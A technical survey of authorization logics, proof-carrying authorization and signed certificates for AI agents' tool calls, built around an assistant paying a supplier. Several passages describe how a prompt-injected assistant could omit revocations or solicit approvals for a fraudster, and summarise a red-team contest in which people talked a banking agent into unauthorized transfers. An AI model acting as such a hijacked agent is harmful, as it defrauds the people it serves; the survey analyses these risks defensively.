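A policy with several signers and a few delegations can have consequences that nobody intended. Garg and Pfenning offer a way to look for them in advance. They prove two non-interference results for their logic, which show that certain statements cannot affect certain decisions.

If a policy and the question put to it never mention a principal K, and the policy has no rule that begins "for every principal", then adding "K says s" doesn't change what the bank can prove, for any s, even a contradiction. So a stranger could send the bank any number of signed statements about Acme without making the payment easier or harder to derive.

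The other result covers principals that the policy does mention. It uses a map of which kinds of statement can lead to which others, and says that one kind can influence another only if the map has a path between them. In Ana's case, the finance office's statements about approval lead to `approved`, which leads to `pay`. The assistant's payment requests also lead to `pay`. There is no path from the assistant's statements about approval to `approved`, or from the finance office's statements about payments to `pay`. So whatever they sign, the assistant can never approve a supplier and the finance office can never order a payment.

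Garg and Pfenning's example has four hospitals. The first lets physicians read their patients' records and believes what other hospitals say about who is whose physician. It also accepts a new hospital if two known ones vouch for it. The map has a path to the first hospital's decision from another hospital's statement "this person is the patient's physician", but not from "this person may read the record". A dishonest hospital can therefore still get someone access by lying about who the patient's physician is. A program can always work out whether a path exists.

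The map records kinds of statement but not names or amounts, so it can't show that approving Acme has no bearing on a payment to another supplier. It also covers only statements in the logic, so although the assistant has no path to `approved`, it may still be able to write the finance office a persuasive email. Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues (2020), in *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization*, go somewhat further. They combine authorization with rules about where information may flow, and prove a non-interference result for the resulting logic.

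### Logics that always give an answer

A logic is decidable if some program can take any question in it and always finish with the right yes or no. A policy engine needs a decidable logic because it has to find the answer itself. Abadi and colleagues report that the early logic is undecidable, even in the part that deals only with combinations of principals. The narrower problem of matching a request against an access list is manageable with joint signatures alone or with quoting alone (B saying that A says something), but with both, the time needed can grow exponentially. Abadi and colleagues therefore restricted what an entry on the list may look like, and proved that a simple algorithm then grants exactly the requests that follow from the list.

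Later designers often started from a restricted language. Binder, a policy language from 2002, builds on Datalog, whose rules have the form "this holds if these other things hold". A Datalog rule can refer only to things that already have names and cannot construct new ones, so the number of possible facts is finite. An engine can apply the rules until no new facts appear, then check whether the request is among the facts. Garg and Pfenning note that Binder's queries take only polynomial time. *SecPAL* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006) presents a language in the same style, whose rules can also carry constraints. Garg and Abadi compare its "can act as" relation to "speaks for".

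Biscuit, an open-source token format, puts Datalog into the credential. Whoever holds a token can add checks to it but cannot remove existing ones. For example, Ana's assistant could add "only Acme, only today" before giving its token to Helper. Cedar, Amazon's policy language, also limits what its rules can express.

The logics that Garg and Abadi study fall between these languages and the undecidable logics. They have "says" and "speaks for" but no "for every" over people or amounts. They are decidable, although the worst cases may be slow. Garg and Pfenning add "for every" without Datalog's limits, which makes the logic undecidable in general. They report that this has not been a problem in practice, because proof-search programs have worked well on the policies people write.

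Ana's rule doesn't need a richer logic, but a rule such as "the assistant may run any program that never sends payroll data outside the company" does. A richer logic can at least state this rule, and for many particular programs there is a proof that they satisfy it. The host might search forever for such a proof, but checking a finished one always ends, so proof-carrying authorization leaves the search to the requester.

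## Proof-carrying authorization: the requester supplies the derivation

In *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, Appel and Felten (1999) chose a logic so expressive that no server could be sure of deciding every request in it. The client therefore has to find the proof, and the server only checks it, as in proof-carrying code. Other researchers at Princeton later renamed the method proof-carrying authorization, because it concerns authorization, not just authentication.

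### A few rules and many definitions

Earlier authorization logics came with built-in rules for delegation, and anyone who wanted a new kind of delegation had to add a rule and trust it. Appel and Felten started from higher-order logic, in which "for every" can range over statements as well as things. This is enough to define the vocabulary of access control inside the logic. Here k is a key, P and C are principals, and F is any statement:

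```
keybind(k, P)   means   for every F, if k signed F, then P says F
P controls F    means   if P says F, then F
trustedCA(C)    means   for every k and P, C controls keybind(k, P)
```

The last line describes a trusted certification authority.

In their example, Alice wants to read a file called foo on Bob's server. Bob assumes that Charlie is a trusted authority, that a certain key is Charlie's, and that Alice controls the reading of foo. Alice sends her signed request, Charlie's signed statement about her key, and a derivation of "read foo" from those two statements and Bob's three assumptions. The server verifies the two signatures and checks each step of the derivation. The theorem took 84 words and its proof 123. In the Acme case, the assistant would send the signed statements and lines 10 to 16 of the derivation, and the bank would supply its own rules and the month's total.

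Alice can also use definitions and derived rules that Bob has never seen if she proves the rules from the basic ones, as in Appel's foundational proof-carrying code. The basic rules took 46 lines, plus about a dozen for arithmetic, and the proof checker took 1,540 lines.

Because "says" is a definition, a bank can choose a different version. Appel and Felten define "says directly", which counts only statements signed with the principal's own key. If Ana's rule used it, a request signed by Helper would never count as the assistant's, no matter what the assistant had delegated to Helper. Another bank could keep the ordinary "says" and run the same checker.

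### A web page that asks for a proof

Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, added the method to a standard web server and browser. In their example, a professor puts exam answers online for students of the course CS101, who may read them after 8 p.m. A student requests the page at 9 p.m., and the exchange goes like this:

- The server replies with a challenge, which is to prove that the server says this page is all right to read.
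- A small program on the student's computer signs the request and looks for a proof. It fails, because it doesn't know who may read the page.
- The program asks the server for the rule and tries again. It still has nothing to show that the student takes the course.
- The registrar's key includes a web address. The program follows it and finds a signed statement that the student is enrolled.
- The program sends the finished proof, and the server checks it and returns the page.

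In the proof language, an axiom is a statement without a derivation, so a client could get past a proof checker by sending the challenge itself as an axiom. The server therefore rejects all axioms from the client and adds its own for the signatures it has verified and for the current time. It also checks that the proof answers the challenge, since a client might send a valid proof of something else. A bank would need the same precautions against an assistant that sends `pay(Acme, 480)` as an axiom.

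Bauer and colleagues measured how long a page took to arrive, using a version of the example without the time limit:

| Situation | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---:|
| First visit, nothing stored on either side | 3,219 |
| New page on a site visited before | 989 |
| All the necessary facts already on the client | 600 |
| Page already proved in the same session | 175 |
| Page with no protection | 50 |

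Each further delegation in the chain would have added about 0.6 seconds, because the client had to fail, fetch another fact and try again. Bauer and colleagues thought a purpose-built prover would be more than ten times faster than the general one they used.

### Does the search have to move?

The case for leaving the search to the client comes down to a short argument:

1. Organisations need policies too varied for any one decidable logic.
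2. A logic that can express them all is undecidable, so a server can't count on finding proofs.
3. Checking a finished proof is simple and cheap.
4. The requester should therefore find the proof, and the server should check it.

The need for variety arises mainly between organisations. Appel and Felten wanted certificates from different systems to work together in one proof, once someone had defined each system's terms in the common logic. They did this in simplified form for SPKI, a certificate system of the time, and expected others to follow. A single bank with rules as simple as Ana's gains little from combining certificates this way. Organisations that do want to combine their certificates must first agree on the core logic.

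Undecidability is a weaker reason for moving proof search to the client than the argument suggests. The client in the web system searched with a restricted set of rules and always found a proof if those rules allowed one, so the server could have run the same search. A better reason is that each client can use whatever restricted rules suit its organisation, while the server checks proofs from all of them with one checker. Appel and Felten had suggested that requesters work this way.

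How hard a proof is to check depends on how much detail it contains. Clients of the web system had to write out the type of every variable, which can make a proof exponentially longer. If they left the types out, the server would have to infer them, which is undecidable. A request that carried a ready-made proof took 330 milliseconds, compared with 175 for a page already proved, so sending and checking the proof took roughly 150. That delay is short for a bank transfer but far too long for opening a file.

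A client that searches for the proof also has to collect credentials from wherever they are stored and know the policy, which the server's owner may prefer to keep private. Bauer and colleagues had the server reveal its policy in stages, so a client must prove it may enter a directory before it can see the rules for the files inside.

### Doors that open for a phone

Grey, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, used proofs to control office doors. A small computer at each door sent a challenge to the user's phone over Bluetooth and opened the door when the phone returned a valid proof. *Device-enabled authorization in the grey system* (Bauer, Garriss and colleagues, 2005) described plans for more than 65 doors on two floors.

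The credentials needed for a proof were often on other people's phones or did not exist yet. For example, a student who needs a book from a professor's office may have to ask the professor to sign a delegation on the spot. In *Distributed proving in access-control systems*, Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2005) split the work among the devices instead of having the student's phone fetch every credential and search alone. The device with the most information about a part of the proof assembles that part. They proved that this method succeeds whenever a centralised search would. In their tests, it also needed fewer remote requests and interrupted people less often.

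Involving people made the search harder because the phone had to work out which new credentials would complete a proof, then let the user choose whom to ask. In *Efficient, Usable Proof-Construction Strategies for Distributed Access-Control Systems*, Garriss (2008) found that straightforward search was "so inefficient as to be unusable" in this setting. Garriss's solution, which computed many partial results before the user reached the door, had been in use for almost two years by 2008.

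Bauer's *Smartphone based Access Control* describes a year-long trial of Grey with 19 users. According to Vega's lecture slides on the study, *Smart Phones* (2009), they made about 19,500 access attempts with Grey, and 18 of them were still using it at the end. Three users gave away their keys. Bauer reports that how fast the system seemed was critical to whether people accepted it. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2008) then compared the access rules people wanted with the ones they had set up, and found that Grey matched their wishes better than keys did.

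These results are better evidence about delegation by phone than about proofs. Grey's users could change their policy at the door, even after trying and failing to open it, and Bauer lists this in *Grey* as one of the system's distinguishing features. A central policy engine with a good phone app might have served them equally well, but the study compared Grey only with keys.

### Exchanging a proof for a capability

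A file system may handle several thousand operations a second, which leaves only a few microseconds for each access check. Garg and Pfenning's *A Proof-Carrying File System* (2010) therefore checks each proof once, in advance. The user gives the proof and its supporting credentials to a trusted verifier, which returns a signed permit called a "procap" (proven capability) that names the user, the file and the permission. The file system then checks only the procap, which takes 10 to 100 microseconds once it is in memory. Unpacking, compiling and deleting the OpenSSL source code took 126 seconds, compared with 114 on a similar file system without the checks.

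A permit can become invalid after it is issued, so the verifier copies into the procap every condition it cannot settle in advance, such as an expiry date or a requirement that a certain person still owns the file. The file system tests these conditions at each access. Garg and Pfenning proved that this two-part check gives the same guarantee as checking the whole proof at the moment of access. However, it enlarges the trusted computing base, since the code that handles procaps is about 10,000 lines of C++.

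Appel and Felten had already suggested something similar for devices too simple to run a proof checker. Their example is Doris, a disk controller that trusts Bob to check proofs and acts on his signed statement that one is valid.

Garg and Pfenning write that the reference monitor in Nexus, an operating system from Cornell University, checks proofs directly, without the exchange, even for access to files. Schneider, Walsh and Sirer designed the system's logic, Nexus Authorization Logic, and published it in a journal in 2011.

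A procap would suit permissions that an agent uses repeatedly. Ana's assistant might read the list of approved suppliers a hundred times a day with one proof. A procap for a payment would save nothing, because each payment is different.

### Clocks and withdrawn credentials

The early logic could not express time. Appel and Felten let the server add a reading of its own clock as a premise. In a credential that expires, A then says that F holds if the server's clock shows less than T. Once the clock reaches T, the credential can't be used to prove F. The client has to guess what the server's clock will show when the proof arrives. In the web system's example, the client allows five minutes either side of its own time and adjusts the guess if the server rejects the proof.

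Withdrawing a credential early is harder, because the requester then has to prove that the credential hasn't been revoked. If the finance office cancels Acme's approval, a hijacked assistant can leave the cancellation out of its proof. In Appel and Felten's solution, the office signs "Acme is approved unless I have revoked this" and regularly signs a complete list of its revocations, valid until a stated time. To prove that the approval stands, the assistant needs a current list that doesn't mention Acme.

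Requiring the list avoids the danger of rules with "unless", because hiding it from the bank now blocks the payment instead of letting it through. The assistant could still show an older list that has not expired, so if a list is valid for an hour, the bank could miss a change for up to an hour.

Procaps raise the same problem again, because a user may hold one that depends on a credential its signer has since withdrawn. Garg and Pfenning identified two solutions, though their first version implemented neither. The file system could check every procap against a list of revoked credentials at each access, which makes revocation immediate but slows access. Or the verifier could check the list and issue only short-lived procaps, which adds no work for the file system but delays revocation.

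Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning later built the immediate check in *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*. The check raised the time to read a file's details from 2.6 to about 3.1 milliseconds, and that time hardly changed as the list grew from 1,000 to 10,000 entries.

### Five payments of 480 euros

Suppose Ana's assistant prepares proofs for five payments of 480 euros at the start of the month, when nothing has been spent. Each payment is under the 500-euro limit, and each proof correctly shows that 0 + 480 is at most 2,000. The first four payments fit under Ana's 2,000-euro cap, but the fifth would bring the total to 2,400, which is 400 over. In ordinary logic a premise can be used any number of times, so all five proofs can rely on the premise that nothing has been spent.

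The bank can solve this the same way the file system does. The proof leaves the condition `spent_this_month + 480 <= 2000` open, and the bank tests it just before paying. The condition holds when the total is 0, 480, 960 or 1,440 euros, and fails at 1,920. The bank must test the condition and update the total in a single step.

Another approach is to limit how many times a credential can be used. Linear logic can stop a single proof from exceeding the limit, but it can't stop someone from copying the credential into a second proof for another server. In 2007, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues proposed in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* that each limited credential name a ratifier, a server that counts its uses.

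Bowers and colleagues count a credential as used after the search for a proof ends and before the proof is checked. The search tries many routes that lead nowhere, so using up credentials on every attempt would waste them. If checking a proof used them up, nobody could tell whether the proof was valid just by examining it. The client therefore sends the finished proof to the ratifier, which records the use and signs a statement that is good only for that proof and that request. The server that controls the resource accepts the proof only if this statement comes with it.

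A proof may also depend on several limited credentials with different ratifiers. Either all the ratifiers must record a use or none may, so that someone buying a cinema ticket doesn't lose the money when the last seat has gone. Bowers and colleagues had the ratifiers run a contract-signing protocol, in which either every party gets a fully signed contract or nobody does. The number of messages grows with the cube of the number of ratifiers.

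Morgenstern and colleagues call this slow, and unnecessary when one system does all the checking. They kept the limited credentials in a central database. Just before the system grants access, the database marks all the limited credentials in a proof as used, in one indivisible step. If the system crashes after marking them but before granting access, an administrator has to restore them from the log, but nobody can use them twice. Even with this design, a single limited credential raised the time to read a file's details from 2.6 to 156 milliseconds, because the system had to write to the database.

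The reference monitor in Nexus also counts uses, but its logic doesn't distinguish use-limited credentials from others. Morgenstern and colleagues point out that a client can therefore build a proof that looks correct but that the monitor rejects.

Ana could sign four limited credentials a month, each good for one payment of up to 500 euros. The assistant could then never spend more than 2,000 euros, but it also couldn't make twenty payments of 100 euros, which her rule allows. In a more flexible payment example from Bowers and colleagues, the ratifier belongs to the customer's bank and deducts 100 dollars from the account before it signs. In Ana's case, such a ratifier would only duplicate the bank's ledger. It would be useful if her cap covered accounts at two banks, since neither bank could see the combined total.

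### Why proofs stayed rare

The idea attracted early interest outside access control. Hendler (2001), in *Proof carrying code and proofs*, recommended Appel and Felten's paper to people working on the Semantic Web, a plan to make web content usable by programs. But web services mostly adopted policy engines and bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The designs of the proof-carrying systems suggest some reasons for this.

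To make checks faster, these systems repeatedly replaced proofs with tokens. The web server remembered a session identifier, the file system issued procaps, and Doris relied on Bob's signature. A service that accepts a token can work the same way whether the token was issued after checking a proof or by a policy engine. Garg and Pfenning note that the part of their system that checks procaps would work with any policy system that issued compatible ones. An organisation that wanted fast checks could therefore issue tokens without using proofs at all.

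Proofs also require a lot of the requester. Users of the web system needed an extra program on their computers. Before starting a program, users of the file system had to make sure they had stored procaps for all the files it would open. With a policy engine, the client only has to send its request. Proofs had the most potential between organisations, but the organisations had to share a logic, and the first to adopt it would have had nobody to exchange proofs with. Bauer and colleagues remarked in 2002 that the advantages of the ticket and certificate systems of the day might not outweigh their disadvantages, and the same was probably true of proofs.

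Provers built on language models remove only part of this burden. Finding the proof was seldom the main obstacle, since an ordinary program could find every proof the web system needed. No prover can make up for a missing signature or get two banks to agree on a logic. Agents do save people time, because an assistant can gather credentials and retry without its owner waiting at a screen. Language models could help more with rules that no policy engine can decide, such as the one against sending payroll data outside the company, because finding those proofs may take ingenuity.

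Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, tested how well models justify their own tool calls, using claims instead of proofs. For each call, the model filled in a form stating the call's purpose, target and expected effect, and a server compared these claims with its own records. The results matched the expected ones in 156 of 224 attempts, about 70 percent. With proofs, a similar failure rate would cause delays and refusals but no unauthorized payments.

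Requests for missing credentials could be a greater danger. Grey helped its users by working out which credential would complete a proof and whom to ask for it. A hijacked assistant could do the same for a fraudster by asking the finance office to approve a new supplier, and it would have a valid proof if a clerk signed the approval without looking closely.

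## Signatures, receipts and succinct cryptographic proofs: what each certificate says

Many of the certificates now proposed for agents' tool calls have "proof" in their name or description, but most of them contain no derivation. They are signed records. A signed record may be all a bank needs, but it doesn't support the same conclusions as a proof. Suppose the Acme call reaches the bank with a certificate attached. Depending on what the certificate contains, the bank may be able to conclude one or more of the following:

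- Ana's assistant sent the call.
- Ana, or someone else with authority, approved it.
- A particular policy engine examined the call and allowed it.
- Nobody has altered the record since its author made it.
- A stated condition holds, for instance that the amount is at most 500 euros and Acme is an approved supplier.

The last conclusion does not follow from the others. A clerk can approve a payment that breaks the rules, an engine can have a bug, and an unaltered record can have been false from the start.

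### Who sent the call, and who approved it

A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so it can't show that the assistant sent the call. Madhira adds that it conveys little about whether a specific action is appropriate. If the assistant signs the call with its own key, the bank can check that the assistant sent it and that the amount and recipient haven't changed since it signed. But a hijacked assistant's signature would also be valid.

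Evidence of approval has to come from Ana. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, is concerned with the operator, the company that builds the agent and writes its instructions. If the agent does something the user never wanted, the operator's own logs may be the only record of what the user agreed to. Nelson therefore has the user sign a receipt before the agent starts work. It contains:

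- the actions that the agent may and may not take
- prohibitions that the operator cannot override
- a period of validity
- a hash of the operator's instructions, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does
- optionally, similar fingerprints of the model and of the tool definitions

The receipt goes into an append-only log. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so removing an entry visibly breaks the chain. Before every action, the agent runs up to fourteen checks, starting with whether the user has revoked the receipt. If the operator has changed its instructions since Ana signed, the hashes no longer match and the action stops.

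Nelson acknowledges that a valid receipt does not show that the model now running is the one the user authorized, which is why the receipt can include a fingerprint of the model. Each entry in the list of allowed actions names an operation and a resource but has no field for an amount, so Ana would have to express her 500-euro limit somewhere else. The main defence against prompt injection is a check that the instruction behind an action came from a trusted source. The algorithm skips this check if the action has no source label, and a model that reads its instructions and an invoice as one run of text can't reliably supply that label. The agent also runs the checks itself, so a bank would want to repeat them.

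The protocol is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no standing as a standard. Nelson describes it as one person's proposal in *Individual Submission — draft-nelson-agent-delegation-receipts*. Nelson published version 10 on 13 June 2026, and that version expires on 15 December.

### Conditions that the user signs in advance

Payment companies are working on certificates that do contain amounts. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google started, a user authorizes an agent through signed statements called mandates. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds: a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a hash of a checkout that the merchant has signed, so an agent cannot reuse the approval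 of one shopping basket for another. *AP2 Mandates*, from the documentation for a related commerce protocol called UCP, calls each mandate a "proof", but the mandates contain signatures rather than succinct cryptographic proofs.

If the user is present, they see the final purchase on a screen controlled by ordinary code, not a language model, and sign it there. If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates that set conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars. An open mandate includes the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that one purchase and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies then check whether the purchase meets the user's conditions.

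If Ana had signed a 500-euro limit this way, the verifier could determine that 480 euros is within it by comparing the amounts itself. In effect, the verifier is a policy engine whose rules arrive with the request, signed by the person they protect. Madhira makes much the same argument, that business limits must accompany the agent and not exist only in the receiver's configuration. The drawback is that every verifier must be able to evaluate every type of condition. Anyone who adds a new type to AP2 must also specify the algorithm for evaluating it, and verifiers then have to install that algorithm. A proof checker can accept a new kind of condition without new code, provided someone can define it in the existing logic.

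To stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, AP2 forbids it to present another purchase under that mandate until it has received a signed rejection of the previous one. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, which could ignore this rule, so the verifiers would need their own record of used mandates. The specification leaves delegation between shopping agents for later. It requires the merchant and the payment processor to return signed receipts, which can be used with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

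None of this is settled yet. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops replacements for passwords, and Mastercard has contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent. According to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, a working group will evaluate both and develop them further. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on its own draft framework, which would let companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer authorized an agent to do. These companies don't routinely exchange that information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

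### An engine's signed decision

Uchibeke's passport system, published in March 2026 as the Open Agent Passport, certifies that a policy engine allowed a call. One example passport lets an agent fetch web pages, read files and make payments of up to 5,000 dollars each. It also includes the agent's identifier, current status and a level for how thoroughly someone has verified its owner, from no verification to a check of bank statements. A registry signs the passport. When the agent makes a tool call, the software running the agent pauses the call and asks the engine for a decision. The engine then signs a record of the agent, the tool, the arguments, the decision and the time.

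An auditor who reads this record can conclude that the engine allowed the Acme payment. To conclude that the payment was within the limits, the auditor must either trust the engine or rerun the same policy on the same passport and call. Rerunning it should give the same answer, because the engine uses no language model and the rules contain only simple comparisons. The design also assumes that the agent's software consults the engine every time and that nobody has stolen the signing keys.

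A passport can state a daily cap, but version 1.0 evaluates each call on its own. Uchibeke acknowledges that a series of small transfers could therefore exceed a combined limit, and plans to add running totals in the next version. Until then, Ana's monthly limit would need a separate check.

### What the Passport's test measured

Uchibeke's live test with a $5,000 bounty was a public contest with five levels, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The first and last used the same model, the same interface and the same engine, but different policies:

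| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |
| Decisions by the engine | 586 | 1,911 |
| Share of those decisions that were refusals | 1% | 100% |

Under the permissive policy, which allowed any recipient and high amounts, 202 attempts never reached the engine because the model declined to make a transfer. The engine allowed 581 of the 586 attempts that did reach it, because the policy permitted nearly everything. Another seven successes date from before the engine was fully in place.

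The policy must explain most of the difference between the two levels, since the engine was present at both. But Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy in one place as granting no capabilities and setting a limit of $0. Under that policy no payment request, honest or not, can succeed, so a success rate of zero is predictable without an experiment. Elsewhere the paper describes the policy as permitting transfers to listed recipients within set limits, which would make the result more informative.

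In several sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and the engine still refused. This supports putting the decision outside the model, but it doesn't show that certificates help, since an engine that didn't sign its decisions would have blocked the same transfers. Participants also chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the system.

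The median decision time of 53 milliseconds comes from a separate benchmark of 1,000 requests to the company's cloud service and excludes network latency. Signing took about 10 milliseconds and evaluating the policy about 15. Running the engine locally was slower, at 174 milliseconds, because each decision started a separate Python process.

### Records that someone can replay

A company may run agents on several platforms, each with its own logs. Publishing a file might appear as a typed command on one platform and as a tool call on another. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a common certificate with five parts:

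- **Envelope:** the action, the agent, who requested it, who owns the policy and where the action's effects go, including whether it used a company account or a personal one.
- **Runtime receipts:** the platform's records of its own checks before and after the tool ran.
- **Approval receipts:** who approved the action, when and as part of which process.
- **Replay state:** the evidence needed to work through the decision again.
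- **Integrity data:** hashes and other material that reveal later changes.

Wang uses "proof" to mean evidence that gives the same result when replayed. The system recomputes the envelope, the risk assessment and a fingerprint of the whole record, and compares them with the stored versions. If they all match, an auditor can conclude that the record is complete and unchanged, and that the system would make the same decision again. A decision based on a faulty rule would also pass this test, because the rule gives the same wrong answer both times.

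The certificate also shows whether an approval could have stopped the action, which most records leave out. If the finance office must approve the Acme payment before the bank sends it, withholding approval stops the payment. If the system is notified of the payment only afterwards, it can record an approval but couldn't have enforced one. A field that said only "approved" would look the same in both cases.

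Wang's test ran 24 scenarios on each of four types of platform, for 96 runs in total. The system had to allow an action, simulate it first, ask a person or block it. It chose correctly every time, while a set of fixed rules was correct 58 percent of the time. The perfect score is hard to interpret because Wang designed the benchmark and has kept its scenarios secret. Removing the integrity data gave a more useful result. All the decisions stayed correct, but the fingerprints no longer matched in any run. A system can make good decisions without keeping tamper-evident records, and vice versa. Only about 52 percent of the expected runtime receipts were available, since some platforms report an action only after it has happened.

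### A permission that works once

The bank may also want assurance that a decision still applies when the money moves. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, define a profile called EBL-Core that separates the decision, the permission and its use. The Acme payment would go through these stages:

1. The system fixes every detail of the call, including the recipient, amount and account. Changing any of them later creates a different call, which needs a new decision.
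2. It tests the call against a root policy and an operational policy. The operational policy can add restrictions but can't loosen the root policy. Evidence that is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status counts as a failure.
3. It produces a release contract, which records the inputs, the decision and a derivation of the decision. This contract does not itself permit anything.
4. If the decision was to allow the call, the system can issue a grant for that one call.
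5. When the bank is about to pay, it checks the conditions again. It makes the payment and uses up the grant in a single step.

This certificate is closer to a proof than the others so far because it includes a derivation. A verifier checks that each step follows the profile's rules and that the last step gives the recorded decision, but it takes the evidence as given. Wu and colleagues state that a valid grant does not show that the evidence is true, that the system understood what the user wanted, or that the agent has no other way to make the payment.

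The second round of checks requires the facts that the decision relied on to be exactly the same as before. Suppose the month's total of 1,300 euros is one of those facts, and a payment of 20 euros to another supplier goes through first. The Acme grant is then invalid and the system has to decide again, even though 1,320 plus 480 is only 1,800. The proof-carrying file system avoided this by leaving such conditions open and testing them at the moment of access.

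In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to redeem the same single-use grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. The grants were kept in one computer's memory, where single use is easier to enforce than it is across several banks.

### Turning a rule into an equation

Suppose the bank should be able to confirm that a condition holds without seeing all the data or repeating the work. A succinct cryptographic proof makes this possible. It is a short piece of data that convinces a verifier that some calculation came out right, and it can stay short even if the calculation was long. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching such proofs to agents' actions. The first step is to turn the rule into a polynomial, an expression built from addition and multiplication, that equals zero exactly when the rule holds:

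| Rule | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| x equals y | (x − y)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |
| P holds for every entry in a table | the sum of P over all entries |

A statement has the value 0 if it is true and a positive value if it is false. Squares are never negative, so a sum of them is zero only if every term is zero. A product is zero if at least one factor is.

An example is the rule "the amount is at most 500 and the supplier is approved", where amounts are in whole euros and the approved suppliers are numbers 12, 31 (Acme) and 47. The condition that supplier s is approved means that s equals 12, 31 or 47, and this condition becomes a product of three squares.

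The amount takes more work, because "at most" isn't an equation. Gabbay's simplified presentation gives such a test the value 0 or 1 and leaves the details to the proof system. A standard method uses binary digits. Nine binary digits can represent any number from 0 to 511, so if the amount a is between 0 and 500, then 500 − a has a nine-digit binary form. The full rule is then:

```
  (500 - a - (b0 + 2*b1 + 4*b2 + ... + 256*b8))^2
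+ b0^2 * (b0 - 1)^2  +  ...  +  b8^2 * (b8 - 1)^2
+ (s - 12)^2 * (s - 31)^2 * (s - 47)^2
= 0
```

The second line forces each digit to be 0 or 1. For the Acme payment, 500 − 480 is 20, which is 16 + 4, so the prover sets b4 and b2 to 1 and the rest to 0. All three lines are then zero. For a payment of 900 euros, the digits would have to add up to −400, which is impossible. For 480 euros to supplier 32, the last line is 400 × 1 × 225, which is 90,000 rather than zero.

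This encoding wrongly accepts a payment of −5 euros, because 505 also fits in nine binary digits. It needs another condition that rules out negative amounts. Mistakes like this are easy to make, and even a flawless cryptographic proof would not reveal them.

The digits are an example of a witness, the extra values a prover supplies to make the equation work. In a long calculation the witness may contain millions of values. Many proof systems encode these values in polynomials to avoid checking them one by one. The prover first commits to the polynomials, so that it can't change them later, and then shows that they satisfy the required equations at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the points come from a range of 2¹²⁸ numbers, a false equation has almost no chance of passing. Unlike a derivation, a succinct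 proof has no steps for a checker to follow. It also has a tiny chance of error and relies on assumptions about what attackers can compute.

### Proving that a derivation exists

The same method can handle reasoning in several steps. Gabbay's example is the calculation of 2² = 4, where each power comes from the one before:

| Step | Base | Exponent | Result | Earlier step used |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
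| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | not needed |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The polynomials check that each row either is the starting case or follows from the row it points to. A table with only the last row would fail this check, even though 2² is 4, because that row points to a step that isn't there.

A derivation in authorization logic has a similar structure, since each line is a premise or follows from earlier lines. So the assistant could, in principle, lay out the Acme derivation as a table and give the bank a succinct proof that the table is valid. This might suit a long chain of delegations that the companies involved don't want to disclose.

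### What the verifier does not have to see

Gabbay's certificate identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the approved verification settings, and includes the cryptographic proof. The proof establishes that there are private values that make the polynomial zero. In a zero-knowledge version, the verifier learns nothing else about those values.

The bank has to see the recipient and the amount to make the payment, but the company could hide its list of approved suppliers. The proof would then show only that some list containing the recipient exists, so a hijacked assistant could make up a list that includes a fraudster's company and produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the finance office would sign a hash of its real list, and the rule would require the hidden list to match that hash.

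Privacy matters more in Madhira's example from aerospace manufacturing, where a supplier may have to show that a part meets its specification without revealing how it made the part or which subcontractors it used. Here too, someone has to vouch for the hidden test results, because a cryptographic proof can't show that anyone measured the part properly.

Succinct proofs can also show that a policy engine's program ran correctly. Zero-knowledge virtual machines, such as RISC Zero and Cairo, produce proofs of this kind. The bank could use one to confirm that the program returned "allow" for the Acme call, whereas a signature shows only that someone with the engine's key said it did. Gabbay's approach starts from the rule and doesn't involve the engine's program.

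Gabbay notes that a certificate does not show that the policy was wise, that the program translating it into polynomials has no bugs or that the people in charge chose the right settings. The paper gives no proving times and leaves benchmarks for future work, so the computing time needed per tool call is unknown. For Ana's amount limit, almost any extra time would be too much, because the bank can compare 480 with 500 in far less than a millisecond. A proof could be worth the extra time when the data is confidential or the calculation is long.

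### The Acme call with each certificate

The table shows what the bank could conclude about `pay(Acme, 480)` from each certificate, assuming all signatures are valid and nobody has stolen a key. "On its word" means the bank has to trust the system that made the record.

| Certificate | The assistant sent it | Ana approved it | An engine allowed it | The record is unaltered | At most 500 euros, and Acme is approved |
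|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's signature | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Delegation receipt | No | Payments in general | No | Yes | No |
| Open and closed payment mandates | Yes | Yes, on conditions | No | Yes | Yes, if Ana signed these conditions and the verifier tests them |
| Passport with signed decision | On its word | No | Yes | Yes | On its word |
| Wang's action certificate | On its word | On its word | On its word | Yes | Replay gives the same decision |
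| Execution grant with release contract | On its word | On its word | Yes | Yes | Follows from the recorded evidence |
| Proof in authorization logic | Yes | Yes, through her rule | Not needed | Yes | Follows from the signed statements and the bank's own premises |
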